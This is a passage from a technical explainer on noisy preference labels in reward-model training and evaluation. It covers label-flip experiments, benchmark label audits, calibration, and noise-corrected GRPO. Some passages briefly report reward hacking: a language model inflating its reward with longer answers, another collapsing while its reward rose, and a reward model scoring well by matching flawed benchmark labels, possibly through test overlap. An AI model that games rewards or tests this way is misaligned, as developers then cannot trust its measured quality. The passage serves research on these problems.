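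For a small model, the whole test can run on one consumer graphics card. Two passes of RW-DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 3.2 hours on an RTX 4090. Testing four versions with three kinds of error and three seeds would take 36 runs, or about 115 hours at that rate.

### Adding flips to clean labels

Real labels have an unknown error rate, so in the first runs the developer should start with clean labels and flip some of them. If 10% of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 20% would leave 26% wrong, and a model given an error rate of 20% would have the wrong number. Pan and colleagues used datasets that Cleanlab had rated nearly clean and flipped labels only in the training sets, but expert-checked labels are a safer starting point.

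Three conditions cover the main cases. In the first, the developer adds no flips, to measure the harm done by an unnecessary warning. In the second, the developer flips 20% of the labels at random, to measure how well each loss handles the errors it assumes. In the third, the developer flips 40% of the labels on comparisons where the shorter response is better. If those are half of all comparisons, the overall error rate is again 20%, but every flipped label favors the longer response.

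A harsher version flips 70% of those labels, so most of them are wrong, and methods that discount labels conflicting with the model's predictions should fail. Cho and colleagues also added ties, tested their method on data where people disagreed, and ran controls for self-confirmation, the risk that a method keeps reinforcing its own predictions.

The developer must estimate ε with a method that would also work on real data, so it cannot use the record of which labels were flipped. The last step is to repeat the comparison on the real training labels, because artificial flips only approximate real mistakes.

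### What wrong test labels hide

Suppose a model picks the better response with probability a, and the test labels have random errors at rate ε. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

s = (1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a)

At ε = 0.2, true accuracies of 85% and 90% appear as 71% and 74%. The 5-point gain shrinks to 3 points, which is harder to tell from chance. If the two models rank 15% of comparisons differently, the measured gain would be twice its standard error with about 240 correctly labeled comparisons, or about 660 when 20% of the labels are flipped.

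If the errors are random and ε is known, the developer can recover the true accuracy:

a = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Systematic errors in the test labels can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose the labels come from the raters in the earlier example, 70% of whom always choose the longer response. A model that always prefers the longer response then agrees with 850 of the 1,000 labels and scores 85%, though its true accuracy is 50%. A perfect model agrees with only 650 and scores 65%.

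With ε = 0.35, the correction for random errors puts the accuracy of the model that favors longer responses at 167%, which is impossible, so the errors can't be random. A milder bias could distort the result without producing an impossible value.

Published tests contain errors of this kind. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, including four used to test reward models and judges. Stronger models normally agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones, so Land and Bikel looked for questions where the weaker of 114 models agreed with the label more often. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong after weighing the opinions of several strong models.

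Some errors came from the way the tests were built. RM-Bench sometimes pairs a very short "better" response with a detailed one containing a planted mistake, and being too short can be a worse fault than the mistake. On preference tests, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for other reward models, and this agreement raised its score. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the tests or that its developers had optimized it too closely for them. The judge that Luo and colleagues used to compute win rates appears to be the same model or a close variant, which is a good reason to check such results with a second judge.

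However, a label that strong models contradict isn't always wrong. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took 50 RewardBench comparisons that its ten best models often got wrong and asked three annotators to judge each one. The majority vote matched 98% of the original labels. People should therefore check suspicious test labels before anyone changes them.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) measured how much repairing a test set changes its results. They showed a language model similar comparisons as worked examples and flagged labels whose probability changed unusually. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the flagged comparisons and found 191 wrong labels in the HH-RLHF test set. Repairing these labels raised a DPO model's measured accuracy from 68.5% to 69.2%. The gap by which it trailed a model trained on repaired data grew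 only from 0.51 to 0.59 points.

The test may have had many wrong labels even though the change was small. Gemini also judged 18.4% of a random sample of labels to be wrong. At that rate, about 1,570 of the test's 8,552 labels would be wrong, and the repairs would have corrected only about one in eight of them. The true number is uncertain, because two other language models often disagreed with Gemini, and all three agreed on only 48% of the pairs.

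### What to measure

Ranking accuracy on a clean test set shows whether the model has learned to score better responses higher. The developer should also report accuracy separately for comparisons where the shorter response is better and those where the longer one is, because a bias towards longer responses can lower the first figure and raise the second.

Calibration shows whether the scores have the right scale. When a calibrated model gives responses an 80% chance of winning, they win about 80% of the time. Checking this requires individual choices by careful raters, including their disagreements on close calls. If the test records only an agreed verdict for each comparison, exaggerating every gap between scores can improve a model's result.

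Random errors in the test labels can reverse which model appears better calibrated, even though they only shrink differences in ranking accuracy. Suppose the true gap is 3, and a model trained with the standard loss has learned a gap of 1.22 because a fifth of its training labels were flipped. The table shows the average −ln σ(d) on test labels, where lower is better.

| Learned gap | Clean test labels | 20% of test labels flipped |
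|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| 1.22 (too small) | 0.32 | 0.54 |

The model with the wrong scale looks better on the flipped labels, so a developer who relied on that test would reject a correction that had worked.

For methods that weight each pair, the developer should report how many flipped labels and how many clean labels lose weight. In the simulations with flips on easy comparisons, PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips, slightly more than RW-DPO, but it also flagged 15% of the clean labels, while RW-DPO flagged under 1%. Luo and colleagues note that studies routinely omit the figure for clean labels. The developer should also check which clean labels lose weight. If most of them favor short responses, the method is probably giving less weight to the careful raters.

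The last measurement is the quality of the language model trained on the scores. People, or a judge not used in the training, should compare its answers with those of models trained on the other versions' scores. The developer should try several values of β for each version, because a change in the scale of the scores can look like a change in their quality.

### How well accuracy predicts the final result

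Training a language model is expensive, so developers would like to judge a reward model by its accuracy alone. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They used four language models and 13 reward models, and treated another reward model's scores as the truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

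One reason is that errors differ in how much they affect training. An error on a response that the language model almost never writes does little harm, and some errors help. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the push towards a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average is −0.62, so the push is 0.016 for the excellent response and 0.284 for the mediocre one. Training first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stall there. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the push towards it becomes slightly negative, and training favours the excellent one from the start.

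Shang and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response scores below the average for the language model's own responses. This measure usually predicted the final result better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that result was still below 0.4.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores were a good guide to performance when a reward model only has to choose the best of several responses. For reinforcement learning, it concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depends on the training setup.

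Two other studies found problems that accuracy can miss. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored similarly on three benchmarks. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

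A test designed for the intended use may better predict final performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with final performance than other benchmarks, both for choosing among responses and for reinforcement learning. This suggests testing a warning about length bias on responses that the language model itself writes, including long ones.

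### Correcting the rewards during reinforcement learning

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and correct for its errors when using its scores to train the language model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) does this for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. A variant called Dr.GRPO omits the division.

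The correction needs two error rates: ρ₊, the share of wrong answers that the reward model accepts, and ρ₋, the share of right answers that it rejects. It replaces each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

For one reward model, the estimates were ρ₊ = 0.216 and ρ₋ = 0.324. With these estimates, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.70 and a rejected one gets −0.47. On average, right answers receive 1 and wrong answers 0, as they would from a perfect reward model. The unbiased correction for preference labels works the same way.

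The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after training with Dr.GRPO.

| Language model | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | AceMath, 7B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | AceMath, 7B | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On programming tasks, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

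It isn't clear that these gains came from knowing the error rates. Subtracting the average reward cancels the ρ₊ in the numerator, so with Dr.GRPO the correction only multiplies the rewards by a constant, 2.2 in the example. Dividing the penalty β by 2.2 and raising the learning rate to match would have the same effect. In a test with artificial errors, Llama reached 59.8% without the correction, 65.7% with perfect rewards and 71.0% with the correction. If the correction only removed the effect of errors, it shouldn't have beaten perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that it also acts as regularization, but the larger rewards may just have suited this model better. A run with uncorrected rewards and a tuned β would help settle the question.

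Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the constant too. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace that standard deviation with an estimate of its value without errors. With the Llama reward model, Qwen's accuracy was 76.5% uncorrected, 72.8% with only the rewards corrected, and 79.1% with both changes. The paper's derivation implies that the first two methods should be equivalent. Unless an implementation detail explains the 3.7-point difference between them, results vary between runs by more than the full correction gained.

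The error rates are also uncertain. The researchers measured them on 747 correct answers and 747 answers in which they had changed some numbers. A language model's own mistakes may be more convincing than altered numbers, in which case the real ρ₊ is higher. A single pair of rates also can't stop the language model from learning to write the wrong answers that the reward model accepts.

### Checking labels instead of modeling errors

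Instead of modeling errors, a developer can find and fix them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels, 20% of them flipped at random, and $2,000 to spend. Suppose also that an ordinary label costs $0.50, as in the earlier example of repeat labels, and an expert check costs $5. The last column applies the (1 − 2ε)² rule for close comparisons and assumes the loss includes the correct ε.

| Use of the $2,000 | Flips corrected | Worth in clean labels |
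|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3,600 |
| Check 400 random labels | 80 | 3,860 |
| Check 400 flagged labels, 40% of them flipped | 160 | 4,050 |
| Buy 4,000 more ordinary labels | 0 | 5,040 |

If the errors are random, the money is best spent on more labels, unless a check costs less than about $0.90 for a label picked at random or $1.60 for a flagged one. A language model can check labels for less than that, but it may share the raters' biases.

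If the errors are systematic, more labels from the same raters only repeat them. Having experts check a random sample of 400 labels can expose the problem. In the length-bias example, the shorter response would be better in about 200 of those comparisons, and the experts would contradict about 140 of those 200 labels. The corrected losses need an estimate of ε, which the same check provides, so modeling the errors requires some relabeling anyway. Checking only flagged labels would overestimate ε, because they are wrong more often than the rest.

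Song and colleagues come closest to measuring the resources required and the benefits on real data. They scored all 160,800 HH-RLHF training comparisons in 9.7 hours on an A100 data center graphics card, sent about 5% of the comparisons to Gemini, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model with DPO on four versions of the data. The accuracies are for the repaired test set.

| Training data | Gemini checks | Accuracy |
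|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 69.18% |
| All flagged comparisons deleted | None | 69.71% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | About 8,500 | 69.57% |
| Confirmed errors repaired or deleted | About 8,500 | 69.77% |

Deleting all flagged comparisons without checking them produced nine-tenths of the best gain, although Gemini classified more than half of them as consistent. The differences are small, and each figure comes from one run. The study compares checking flagged comparisons with deleting them, and none of its four versions used a loss that models the errors.

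*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also found that a reward model trained only on comparisons classified as robust produced a better language model than one trained on the full dataset.

If people can check only some of the labels, *Preference VLM* (2025) suggests a way to choose which ones. It trains robots on labels from a vision-language model, accepts the labels that fit the reward model's predictions, and asks people about a random sample of the uncertain ones. This uses human effort efficiently when errors are random. But if the reward model has already learned a bias, it would accept labels that reflect that bias, so people should also check some labels that nothing has flagged.
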